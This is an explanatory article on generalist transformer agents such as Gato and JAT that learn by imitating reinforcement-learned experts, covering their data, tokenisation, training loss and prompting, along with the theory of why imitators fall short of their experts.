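# Generalist transformer agents trained to imitate reinforcement-learned experts: Gato and its successors

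## What it means to train one agent on the behaviour of many experts

A generalist agent is a single neural network that can act in many environments with one set of learned weights. The same network might play video games, steer simulated bodies and stack blocks with a robot arm. One way to build such an agent is by imitation. Engineers first train many specialists, called experts, each on one task and usually by reinforcement learning. They then record what the experts do and train a new network, called the student, to predict the recorded actions.

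The best-known student is Gato, which DeepMind trained on 604 tasks and presented in May 2022 in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues). Other groups have since built their own students. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) presents one of them, JAT, an openly released model based largely on Gato.

### Reinforcement learning and its specialists

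Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a classic survey, define it as the problem of an agent that must learn how to behave by interacting with a changing environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, say the pixels on a game screen. Its policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, picks a button to press. The environment answers with a new observation and a reward, which is just a number, such as the points scored in that instant. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its observations, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return is the total reward over the episode:

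R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Reinforcement learning aims to find the policy with the highest expected return (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try actions and see what return follows. This is slow, and training often takes hundreds of millions of steps in the environment (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

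The earliest experts in this line of work were deep Q-networks, or DQNs, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). A DQN looks at the screen and outputs, for every available action a in situation s, an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow if the agent takes that action and plays well from then on. To play, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. To learn, it moves each estimate towards a target:

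r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The target contains the network's own estimates, so it shifts as the network learns.

This worked on many Atari games with the same architecture and training procedure. But a network trained for one game could not play another well, as the textbook chapter in *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, so each game needed its own network.

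The obvious remedy is to train one network on all the games at once. *Actor-Mimic* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) trained a single DQN on eight Atari games. The network did reasonably well on a few, such as Boxing and Enduro, but made almost no progress on Breakout and Pong. Giving each game its own upper layers hardly helped. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015) tried ten games, and in preliminary runs the joint DQN failed to beat chance on most of them.

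Rusu and colleagues blamed interference between the policies, differences in reward scale, and the instability of value learning itself. Interference means that a change to the shared weights that improves play in one game worsens it in another. Reward scale matters because if one game gives rewards in thousands of points and another in single points, errors in the first produce far larger corrections, and the shared weights end up fitted mainly to that game. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes how tasks with large or frequent rewards can dominate learning in this way. It rescaled each task's contribution to the updates, which produced a single agent that surpassed human-level performance across a set of 57 Atari games.

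The rule of one specialist per task always had exceptions, and it has become much looser. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), Nauman, Cygan and colleagues still described cloning experts or merging single-task policies as the practical route to a generalist. They then trained value networks of up to a billion parameters by reinforcement learning on many tasks at once, and these beat strong single-task agents. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), one agent trained on 26 Atari games had a higher mean score than 26 separate specialists, though a few very high-scoring games can pull up a mean. Even so, Obando-Ceron and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that much of the field's progress remains within single tasks. Imitation is no longer the only way to get one network that does many things. It now appeals more because it is simple and stable, and because good specialists often already exist.

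### Copying as next-action prediction

Behaviour cloning turns the whole problem into supervised learning, the ordinary kind of machine learning in which a model sees inputs paired with correct answers. The input is what the expert had observed, and the correct answer is what the expert did next. Murphy's early example is a 1989 system that learned to drive. For a student policy π, a common form of the training loss is

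L = − Σ log π(aₜ | everything observed and done before aₜ)

where the sum runs over all the recorded steps. The student pays a penalty whenever it gives a low probability to the action the expert took. If it gave that action a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gave it 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3.

This formula contains no rewards, which explains most of cloning's strengths and weaknesses. A probability lies between 0 and 1 whether a game's scores are in the thousands or in single points, so the problem of reward scale largely goes away. The target is a fixed record, so it does not shift during training. However, the loss does not distinguish an expert's good moves from its blunders, so the student learns to predict both. Murphy also notes that the recordings cover the situations the expert encountered, while the student encounters different ones when it runs. Offline reinforcement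 learning also uses fixed recordings, but its objective includes the rewards, so it can learn something useful from mediocre data.

The student in most recent systems is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer takes a sequence of items, or tokens, and predicts the next one. Each layer computes three vectors for every position in the sequence: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Each position can therefore draw on whichever parts of the sequence are relevant to it, however far back they are. For next-item prediction, a mask hides everything that comes later, because otherwise the model could copy the answer from its input.

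The tokens in this design need not be words. A trajectory is also a sequence, with alternating observations and actions, and a transformer that has learned to predict the actions is a policy. Given the first observation, the model produces an action. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, which is added to the end of the sequence, and the cycle repeats. Earlier steps stay in the input, up to some maximum length, so the action can depend on recent history as well as the current observation.

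### From merged Atari players to Gato

The two groups that failed to train a joint DQN in 2015 found the same workaround, and *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that they posted their papers on the same day. They trained a separate DQN for each game, froze it, and then trained one student to reproduce the behaviour of all of them. Rusu and colleagues called this policy distillation.

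It matters a lot what exactly the student copies. A DQN outputs estimated returns, and these bring the scale problem straight back. Both groups therefore converted the expert's estimates into probabilities:

π_E(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best one. Rusu and colleagues compared the options on single games. On Breakout, a student that copied the raw estimates reached 34% of its teacher's score, one that copied just the teacher's top action reached 78%, and one that copied the probabilities reached 95%. The choice made little difference on Freeway and Pong.

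Rusu and colleagues then merged ten Atari specialists into one network, which scored a geometric mean of 89.3% of its teachers' level, ranging from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest. This student was four times the size of a teacher, and it had a separate output layer for each game and a label identifying the game. A smaller experiment on three games is cleaner evidence for copying, because it compared two networks with the same architecture. A DQN trained jointly on the three games reached 83.5% of the specialists' scores, while the distilled student reached 116.9%. The researchers took the student's higher scores than its teachers as a sign that distillation acts as regularisation, discouraging a network from fitting noise.

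Parisotto and colleagues trained their student on eight games, with a network no larger than a single expert. They described it as close to expert level on seven of the eight, which is generous. Its average score late in training was 59% of the expert's on Crazy Climber, 68% on Space Invaders, 78% on Pong and only 28% on Seaquest, though it reached 127% on Breakout and 288% on Atlantis. In their method, Actor-Mimic, the student played the games itself and the experts supplied the targets for the situations it reached, unlike in Rusu and colleagues' policy distillation, where the student learned from games the teachers played.

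For some years this remained a technique for families of similar tasks. In June 2021, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the other main idea behind Gato, which was to treat control as sequence prediction. It trained a transformer on recorded trajectories to predict each action from the recent past and the desired remaining return. The model matched or beat established offline methods on most of the paper's benchmarks, without estimating values as DQN does. However, Reed and colleagues observe that the Decision Transformer and its relatives shared an architecture across tasks but learned different weights for each.

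Gato combined the two lines of work, using one set of weights for every task, as in 2015, and a transformer that predicts the next token, as in 2021. It also shared researchers with the earlier work. Parisotto was one of its lead authors, and its co-authors Gómez Colmenarejo and Raia Hadsell had both worked on policy distillation. Reed and colleagues trained the model "in a purely supervised manner", on text as well as on actions. The Atari students of 2015 learned from the expert's relative preferences over all the available actions, while Gato learned only from the action the expert took. Gato's training was therefore plain behaviour cloning, although researchers often call both methods distillation.

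### Scoring a student against its expert

Raw returns are useless for comparing tasks, because a return of 50 may be superb in one and dismal in another. The usual fix is the expert-normalised score:

normalised score = (student's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

Reed and colleagues report Gato's control results on a scale where a policy that acts at random scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. *ANO* (2026) defines scores for simulated robot bodies with the same formula.

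In one invented game, random play earns 100 points, the expert 1,100 and the student 850. Subtracting the random score from the other two gives the student 750/1,000, or 75%. In a second game, random play earns −20, the expert 20 and the student 10, so the student scores 30/40, also 75%. Plain ratios of student to expert would be 77% and 50%. Real tasks need the subtraction too, because random returns can be negative. For the HalfCheetah running task in D4RL, a standard collection of offline data, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference scores of −280 for random play and 12,135 for the expert. The 2015 percentages are plain ratios, so the 89.3% reported by Rusu and colleagues is not on the same scale as Gato's figures.

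The formula can mislead at both ends of the scale. If random play scores very badly, every other agent looks good. Suppose random play earns −1,000 and the expert earns 100. A student that earns 0 then scores 91%. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test suite for groups of interacting agents, had this problem with a game called Coins, where the random agent did so badly that every trained agent appeared strong. At the upper end, 100% means only that the student is as good as its particular expert. The DQN expert on Seaquest was poor by human standards, so a perfect copy of it would be poor too. Some researchers also cap scores at the expert's level, as in *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which hides whether a student beat its expert or only equalled it.

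### Matching, new tasks and goals

How closely does a student match its experts on the tasks it trained on? Normalised scores answer that fairly directly, with the cautions above.

It is harder to establish whether the student can handle a new task. The test requires a held-out task, one whose data the student never saw. The kind of help the student gets also matters. Its weights may be trained further on a little new data (fine-tuning), or it may get only some demonstrations or experience in its input, with its weights unchanged (in-context adaptation). Parisotto and colleagues got early, mixed results when they used their student's weights as the starting point for reinforcement learning on seven new Atari games. Learning was clearly faster on three, but seemed to be slower on Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the set.

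The remaining question is whether a student pursues goals or only reproduces what its experts did. An agent pursues a goal if it chooses actions because they lead to some outcome, and changes its behaviour suitably when they no longer do. Scores cannot settle this, as an example from the same experiments shows. In one of the minigames that make up Krull, set on a spider's web, frantic jumping earns many points. The DQNs that Parisotto and colleagues trained on Krull learned to lose a life deliberately in the opening minigame so as to reach the web sooner. A student that cloned one of these agents would lose the same life at the same moment and score about as much, whether it did so to reach the web or because the recordings contain that behaviour. To tell the two apart, one would have to alter the game so that dying no longer led to the web, and see whether the student kept dying. The expert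 might well keep dying too if its own learning were switched off.

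## How Gato was built and who its experts were

Gato learned from a fixed set of recorded data. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) counts 604 tasks in it, made up of 596 control tasks, which amount to 1.5 trillion tokens, and eight datasets of text and images. Control tasks made up 85.3% of the data Gato trained on.

### The experts

Reed and colleagues trained the experts with several reinforcement learning algorithms. For Atari and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they used Muesli, which improves its policy using a learned model of future rewards and values. They also used IMPALA, in which many copies of an agent play at once and send their trajectories to a central learner, and R2D2, which builds on DQN and has a memory. For simulated bodies and robot arms, which need continuous actions such as torques, they mostly used D4PG and MPO. D4PG learns to estimate returns and shifts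 the policy towards actions with higher estimates. MPO samples several actions, weights them by their estimated returns and trains the policy towards the better ones.

| Domain | Control tasks | Share of training data | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 79 | 19.5% | Muesli |
| Sokoban | 1 | 1.3% | Muesli |
| DM Lab (first-person 3D levels) | 254 | 9.4% | One IMPALA agent, trained on 18 levels |
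| Procgen (16 games with generated levels) | 16 | 5.3% | R2D2 |
| DM Control Suite from state features, including randomised versions | 82 | 10.7% | D4PG |
| DM Control Suite from pixels | 28 | 7.1% | MPO |
| Modular RL (walking bodies with limbs removed) | 38 | 8.2% | D4PG, separately for each body |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 9.0% | MPO |
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 9.1% | Scripted bot |
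| Manipulation Playground (simulated robot arm) | 4 | 1.7% | Offline agent trained on human demonstrations |
| RGB stacking, simulated and real | 2 | 2.7% | Vision policy copied from an MPO teacher |
| Playroom (simulated 3D room) | 1 | 1.3% | Not stated |

The 596 tasks are less varied than they appear from the count alone. Of the 82 Control Suite tasks with state features, 52 come from 26 tasks that each appear in two versions, one with physical properties such as joint stiffness and body density rescaled by 5–10% and the other by 20–40%. The 38 Modular RL bodies are all variants of a standard walker, humanoid or hopper.

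DM Lab accounts for more than two fifths of Gato's control tasks, and its expert had trained on few of them. Reed and colleagues trained a single IMPALA agent on 18 levels whose maps change with every episode, then ran it on those 18 and on 237 hand-built levels that test skills such as climbing stairs or using a particular tool. They kept one of the 255 levels back for a later test. The recorded agent had never trained on roughly 40% of Gato's control tasks. It may still have played many of these levels well, since the 18 were chosen to teach broad skills. But a score of 100% on a hand-built level means that Gato matched an agent that had not trained on that level, which is a lower bar than matching a specialist.

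In BabyAI, an agent in a grid of rooms gets an instruction such as "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you". The expert was a program, the bot that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues describe in *BabyAI* (2018), the paper that introduced the platform. The bot breaks the instruction into subgoals and puts them on a stack. If it has to reach a key it has not yet found, it adds an exploration subgoal on top, and if a locked door blocks the exploration, it adds a subgoal to get that door's key. A search routine finds the shortest path to each target.

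Reed and colleagues mention that this bot has extra information, but accounts differ on how much. Gallouédec and colleagues, who used the same bot for JAT, write that it has access to the full state of the environment. According to Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, it records which cells it has seen so that it uses only what it could have learned by exploring. It does receive the instruction already parsed into a tree, whereas a student has to interpret a string of words. It also never forgets a cell, while a transformer loses whatever falls out of its context window. On this description, the bot has no map of unseen rooms and has less privileged information than Gallouédec and colleagues suggest.

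A scripted expert can also be harder to imitate than a learned one. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured how many demonstrations a network needed to reach 99% success on a simple level, where the agent must go to a red ball among grey boxes. The network needed 8,400 to 12,400 demonstrations from the scripted bot, but only 1,500 to 2,100 from an agent that had learned the level by reinforcement learning. The gap was smaller on two other levels, a factor of 1.5 to 2. They suggest that the learned expert was easier to imitate because it had the same architecture as the student. Gato did not share an architecture with the bot, but it had 100,000 bot episodes for each level and could pool what it learned across 46 levels.

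For the four Manipulation Playground tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded an agent that had learned from camera images of human demonstrations. It was trained with critic-regularised regression, an offline method that clones recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a better estimated return than usual. Gato, however, trained on the simulator's exact physical state, which is better information than the images its expert used.

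The block-stacking expert was itself trained to imitate another policy. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) set a robot arm the task of putting a red object on a blue one, with a green one in the way. The objects have awkward shapes, and some bottom pieces have slanted sides, so the robot may first have to tip them over using the top piece. The team first used MPO to train a teacher in simulation, where it received the exact positions of the objects. A real robot doesn't have this information, so they trained a second policy to reproduce the teacher's actions from two camera images and the arm's own joint readings. This second policy produced the stacking data for Gato.

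For that step, Lee and colleagues had the student act while the teacher supplied the targets, as in Actor-Mimic. This worked significantly better than plain behaviour cloning from the teacher's recordings, because the student learned to correct its own mistakes. Gato then learned from recordings of the vision policy by behaviour cloning, the weaker of the two methods.

### Recording experts that were still learning

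For most of Gato's simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues saved part of the experience that each expert agent generated during its training. For Atari, they trained a Muesli agent for 200 million steps per game and recorded a random sample of around 20,000 episodes along the way. They collected the Procgen and Modular RL data similarly, with 30 separate training runs for each Modular RL body. For JAT, Gallouédec and colleagues instead finished training each expert before recording any data. On Meta-World, for example, they trained one agent per task and then had it generate 10,000 episodes.

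Early recordings of this kind contain a lot of incompetent play. Reed and colleagues therefore kept only episodes with a return of at least 80% of the expert return, and they define the expert return as the best average the agent sustained over a run of consecutive episodes:

expert return = max over j of (R_j + R_{j+1} + … + R_{j+W−1}) / W

R_j is the return of the j-th recorded episode. The window W is 1,000 episodes or a tenth of the recordings, whichever is smaller. Averaging over the window prevents one lucky episode from setting the standard.

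Suppose an expert has 20,000 recorded episodes, so W is 1,000, and its best 1,000 consecutive episodes average 500 points. The cut-off is then 400, and episodes that scored above that are kept regardless of when in training they were recorded. For the stacking robot, the team instead kept only the trajectories that ended in a successful stack.

This makes "the expert" a slightly misleading phrase for many of Gato's tasks. For each of these tasks, Gato trained on a mixture of policies from one agent at different stages of its training, and the recordings aren't labeled by policy. Two episodes that both pass the cut-off may solve the task in different ways. Agents in training also usually take some random actions to explore, and some of those must have ended up among the actions Gato learned to predict. But the mixture probably covers more situations than a fully trained agent would have encountered,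 including recoveries from errors that such an agent no longer made.

The filter is also the only place where rewards affect Gato's control training, because neither the model's input nor the cloning loss includes them. An episode that just clears the cut-off counts as much as a perfect one.

### Turning recordings into tokens

A transformer takes a sequence of vectors, so Reed and colleagues needed a common format for words, pictures, buttons and joint angles. They first turned everything except images into integers:

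- Text is split into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Discrete values such as button presses become integers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous values such as joint angles and torques become integers from 32,000 to 33,023.

The first two ranges overlap, so the integer 5 may stand for a piece of a word or for a button, and the model has to tell them apart from context. A lookup table, learned during training, then turns each integer into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The model cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order, and a small convolutional network turns each patch into a vector without first converting it to integers.

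Continuous values need the most work, because one sensor may report hundredths and another hundreds. The model first squeezes observed values with a formula known as mu-law companding, which the earlier audio model WaveNet also used:

F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(μ|x| + 1) / ln(μM + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256

For a joint reading of 1.0, the numerator is ln 101, or about 4.615, and the denominator is ln 25,601, or about 10.150. Their ratio is about 0.455. Gato then divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins. The value 0.455 lies (0.455 + 1)/2 of the way along this range, which puts it in bin 744, counting from zero. Adding 32,000 gives token 32,744.

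Because of the logarithm, most of the bins cover small values. Every reading from about 0.984 to 1.004 becomes token 32,744, so the resolution near 1 is about 0.02. Near zero it is about 0.0002, and near 256 a single bin covers more than 5 units. Anything beyond 256 goes into the last bin. Actions already lie between −1 and 1 in all of Gato's environments, so they skip the formula and go into the equal bins, each about 0.002 wide.

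Gato represents a torque as one of 1,024 symbols. When the correct bin is 744, the loss penalises a prediction of 745 as much as a prediction of 12, so the model has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins mean nearly the same thing. The benefit is that the model can express two separate possibilities. If an expert passed an obstacle on the left in half of its episodes and on the right in the other half, the model can give each steering value a probability of one half. Gallouédec and colleagues had JAT output continuous actions directly and penalised the squared error. Predicting the average minimises that error, but in this example the average steers into the obstacle.

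Finally, the tokens go in order of time, and each timestep consists of the observation, a separator and the action. When observations are large, few timesteps fit into the context window. The stacking robot has two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels, each split into 64 patches, so the images alone take up 128 positions per timestep. With the other tokens, at most seven timesteps fit into a window of 1,024, which is about a third of a second at the robot's 20 steps per second. JAT uses two vectors per timestep, one for the observation and one for the action. Gallouédec and colleagues calculate that its window therefore holds 19 times as many timesteps as Gato's on Atari and more than 25 times as many on Meta-World.

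### The masked loss and the training run

Gato's training is next-token prediction with some of the tokens left out of the score. For a batch of sequences, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

Here θ is the model's weights, b runs over the sequences in the batch, l runs over the positions in a sequence, and s_l is the token at position l. The mask m(b, l) is 1 if that token is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore uses image patches and joint readings to predict later tokens, but is not trained to predict them. In the stacking task, each timestep has more than 130 positions, and the loss covers only the five that encode the action (four velocities and a gripper command).

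Reed and colleagues left the prediction of observations to future work, and Gallouédec and colleagues later tested it. They trained JAT on six tasks with a loss that mixed the two kinds of error:

L = κ · L_obs + (1 − κ) · L_act

With κ at zero, as in Gato, the model reached 94.5% of the expert's score. With κ at 0.005 it reached 99.1%, while a κ of 0.5 appeared to hinder learning. The test was narrow, covering only six tasks on which the model already does well, and the best weight might differ in a larger mixture. Still, the result suggests that Gato's designers gave up some performance by masking the observations. The masking also matters for the question of goals, because an agent that picks actions for their outcomes needs some way to anticipate those outcomes, and Gato's loss did not directly train it to do so in its control tasks.

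The main model has 1.18 billion parameters in 24 layers. Reed and colleagues chose this size so that the model could control a real robot in real time. They also trained versions with 79 million and 364 million parameters for comparison. Training ran for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and took about four days on a 16-by-16 slice of Google's TPU v3 chips. Episodes are usually much longer than 1,024 tokens, so the model trained on randomly chosen stretches of them.

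These figures multiply to about 524 billion tokens, roughly a third of the control data available. Coverage was very uneven because the team mixed the domains in about equal parts, then raised the share of some larger or better datasets by hand. The 51 standard Atari games have only 1.26 billion tokens but made up 9.5% of training, enough for about 40 passes through the data. The more heavily randomised version of the Control Suite has 791 billion tokens but made up 3% of training, so Gato trained on about 2% of it.

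The remaining 14.7% of training was text and images. Nearly half of this came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code. The other seven datasets combine images with captions, questions or surrounding text.

### Prompts that identify the task

In most environments, the task is clear from the observations. A single frame distinguishes Pong from Breakout, and BabyAI includes a written instruction. But several tasks in a domain can share the same body, type of observation and actions. For example, a simulated arm in front of a drawer might be supposed to open it or close it. The student networks of 2015 had a label or a separate output layer for each game, but Gato has neither.

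Reed and colleagues used prompts instead. They began 25% of the training sequences with a stretch of another episode, recorded from the same expert on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, where the final state often shows the expert's goal, and the other half came from a random point. The model could thus learn to identify the task from the example. When they tested Gato on control tasks, they gave it part of a successful demonstration by default.

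A prompt also reduces a subtler problem, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Shaking the foundations* seven months before Gato appeared. Several of them, including Scott Reed and Parisotto, also worked on Gato. In their example, one box contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

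Now suppose the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks a box at random, say box 1. This choice becomes part of its input. In all the recordings, a choice of box 1 meant that the prize was in box 1, so the model predicts with probability 1 that the prize is there, when the true probability is still ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model takes its own action as evidence about the world, although only the expert's action depended on where the prize was. Their remedy is for the model to update on what happens after its action, but not on the fact that it chose that action.

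The arm in front of the drawer could fail in the same way. If its first movement was arbitrary but looked like closing, that movement would count as evidence that the task is to close the drawer, and the arm would go on to close it. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when the observations identify the task. A demonstration in the prompt does this, but it cannot help with facts that change between episodes, such as which box holds the prize.

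Gato may not have needed its prompts much, at least on tasks from its training. Gallouédec and colleagues trained one model on ten Meta-World tasks with no prompts and no reward signal, and its interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, was 97.6%. They conclude that the starting position usually reveals the task. However, this measure favors the model, because confusion between tasks would show up in the worst quarter. The plain average fell further behind that of single-task models, which Gallouédec and colleagues attribute to a few tasks that the model often failed to identify. To address this, they added the latest reward to each observation, which improved results slightly and needs no demonstration. Prompts might have been more valuable if they had let Gato learn tasks it had never trained on, but they did not.

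### Acting one token at a time

To run Gato, Reed and colleagues convert a demonstration into tokens and use the first 1,024 as the prompt. The program then follows the usual cycle of observations and actions, but builds each action one token at a time. It samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the input, and repeats until the action has as many tokens as the environment specifies. It then converts the tokens back into button presses or torques.

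Gato samples an action one token at a time, which keeps the parts of the action consistent. Suppose an expert turned two joints left together half the time and right together the other half. If Gato sampled each joint's torque independently, half of its actions would turn the joints in opposite directions. Instead, it samples the second torque with the first already in its input, so it can match them.

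A prompt of 1,024 tokens fills the whole context window, so each new observation pushes out some of the demonstration. To reduce the effect of this, the team added a Transformer-XL memory at test time, which stores the network's internal results for earlier tokens so that later tokens can still use them. They found that it helped, even though they had not used it in training.

Reed and colleagues had to give up much of this procedure on the real robot. A simulator pauses until the model finishes, but a physical arm needs a command every 0.05 seconds. They therefore cut the context to a single timestep and trained the model with the action tokens in its input set to zero, so that it could produce all parts of an action at once. The largest model still exceeded the limit by about 0.01 seconds. On the robot, Gato therefore chose each movement using only the current camera images and joint readings,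 without a demonstration or any record of its previous actions.

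## What theory predicts when a model copies an expert

Gato learned from recordings of experts, then had to act in situations its own actions had created. Theorists were studying this setup long before Gato, mostly with one expert and one task. Their results give three reasons to expect a model to perform worse than the expert it copies, and describe one way it can do better. Each result depends on conditions that an experiment can vary.

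### Small errors over long episodes

A model that copies its expert almost perfectly can still fail badly, because one wrong action may put it in a situation the expert never encountered. Its training data doesn't show what to do there, so further mistakes become more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length.

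The bound applies to an episode of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert encounters, the student picks a different action from the expert with average probability ε per step.

1. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The student therefore departs from the expert at some point in the episode with probability at most Tε.
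2. If it never departs, it pays the same cost as the expert.
3. If it does depart, it pays at most T more than the expert, because there are only T steps and none costs more than 1.

Writing J for the expected total cost, this gives

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + Tε · T = J(expert) + T²ε

If the student slips on 0.1% of steps, independently each time, then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, of 100-step episodes contain no slip, but only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of 1,000-step episodes do. The bound allows an extra cost of 10 out of a possible 100 in the short episodes and 1,000 out of 1,000 in the long ones, where it guarantees nothing.

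How close a student comes to this worst case depends on the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which errors accumulate this way. The task is to predict a sequence, and the formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a case where one wrong output makes all the following ones wrong until another slip happens to reverse it. With a slip rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000, so a sequence ten times as long has 60 times as many mistakes.

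In other tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from. A simulated walker that stumbles may regain its stride a few steps later. Ross and colleagues capture this with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the student has error rate ε in the situations it reaches by itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. With u = 5 and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost of a 1,000-step episode is at most 5, compared with 1,000 under the quadratic bound. In Sokoban, however, u is large because pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

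This better bound needs a low error rate in the student's own situations, which the expert's recordings may not cover. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to fill the gap:

1. Train a student on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, train again and repeat.

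Actor-Mimic and the team behind Gato's block-stacking expert both used this idea, but Gato itself had only recordings.

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the argument is weaker than it looks. The bound is correct for a given ε, but it leaves open how ε itself changes when episodes get longer. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the kind Gato used. Assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and that the student's network is able to represent the expert exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

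8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible return, n is the number of recorded episodes, and |Π| is the number of different policies the student could have learned. The episode length T affects the loss only through R. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the loss does not grow with episode length. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T, so the loss grows in proportion to length rather than to its square.

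The proof bounds the probability that the student departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. This probability falls as the number of recorded episodes rises, regardless of their length. A student trained on 1,000-step recordings should therefore make fewer mistakes per step than one trained on the same number of 100-step recordings, roughly because each recording contains more examples. This requires the student to use the same weights at every step, as Gato does. Foster and colleagues also proved that, for such students, no method that queries the expert, including DAgger, can improve on this dependence on length in general.

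They tested the prediction by cloning experts on Walker2d, where a stick figure has to walk, and on the Atari game BeamRider. As episodes grew longer, the shortfall stayed about the same or shrank slightly. In a third task, where a model had to close brackets in the right order, the shortfall increased with length. The researchers attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences. Each student in these tests had the same architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert.

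Gato's situation is less favourable. Some of its recorded actions were probably random exploration, and Foster and colleagues show that a randomly acting expert can bring back the quadratic growth when every step earns rewards. Gato also had to fit hundreds of policies into one network with a short context window, so it probably could not represent all of them exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this second problem in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They found that next-token training can produce a student whose errors grow with length even when the same network could have represented a much better one. Any training loss that adds up errors step by step has this weakness, including the losses used in DAgger-style methods. Another way of fitting the model avoids it in principle, but takes an impractical amount of computation.

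Copying an expert is harder when actions are continuous. Foster and colleagues' argument counts exact agreements between student and expert, and a student that can match a button press exactly will almost never match a torque exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two systems that a student cannot distinguish using the recordings. Each system's expert keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. A controller that did nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. In their simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually outperformed every learned policy.

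The theorem for stable systems covers students whose actions vary smoothly with the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. It does not cover students that use history or whose randomness depends on the situation. Well-spread recordings can also prevent the problem. Gato has some protection on all three counts, because it takes recent history as input, samples its torques from 1,024 bins, and learned from experts at many stages of training. JAT also uses history, but its squared-error output is closer to the vulnerable case that the theorem covers. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, committing to several actions at a time and collecting more exploratory data.

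Episode length alone should therefore be a poor predictor of how far a student falls short of its expert. The gap should be largest where mistakes are hard to undo, where the network can't represent the expert's policy well, or where actions are continuous and the recordings cover few situations. An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one at a time. If the network is too small, enlarging it should help. If the recordings lack recoveries from mistakes, adding the expert's actions for situations the student reaches should help more.

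### Information that only the expert had

Some of an expert's choices depend on facts that the student cannot observe. More recordings do not help with these. If z is what the student observes and r is what only the expert knows, the best possible imitation is an average over the hidden fact:

π_S(a | z) = Σ P(r | z) · π_E(a | z, r)

where the sum runs over the possible values of r. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for language models that learn from a teacher with access to a reference solution, and it calls the error that remains the privileged imitation gap. In the example of the prize and the frog, the expert opens the left box in half the recordings and the right box in the other half. The best student therefore picks at random and finds the prize half the time, while the expert always finds it.

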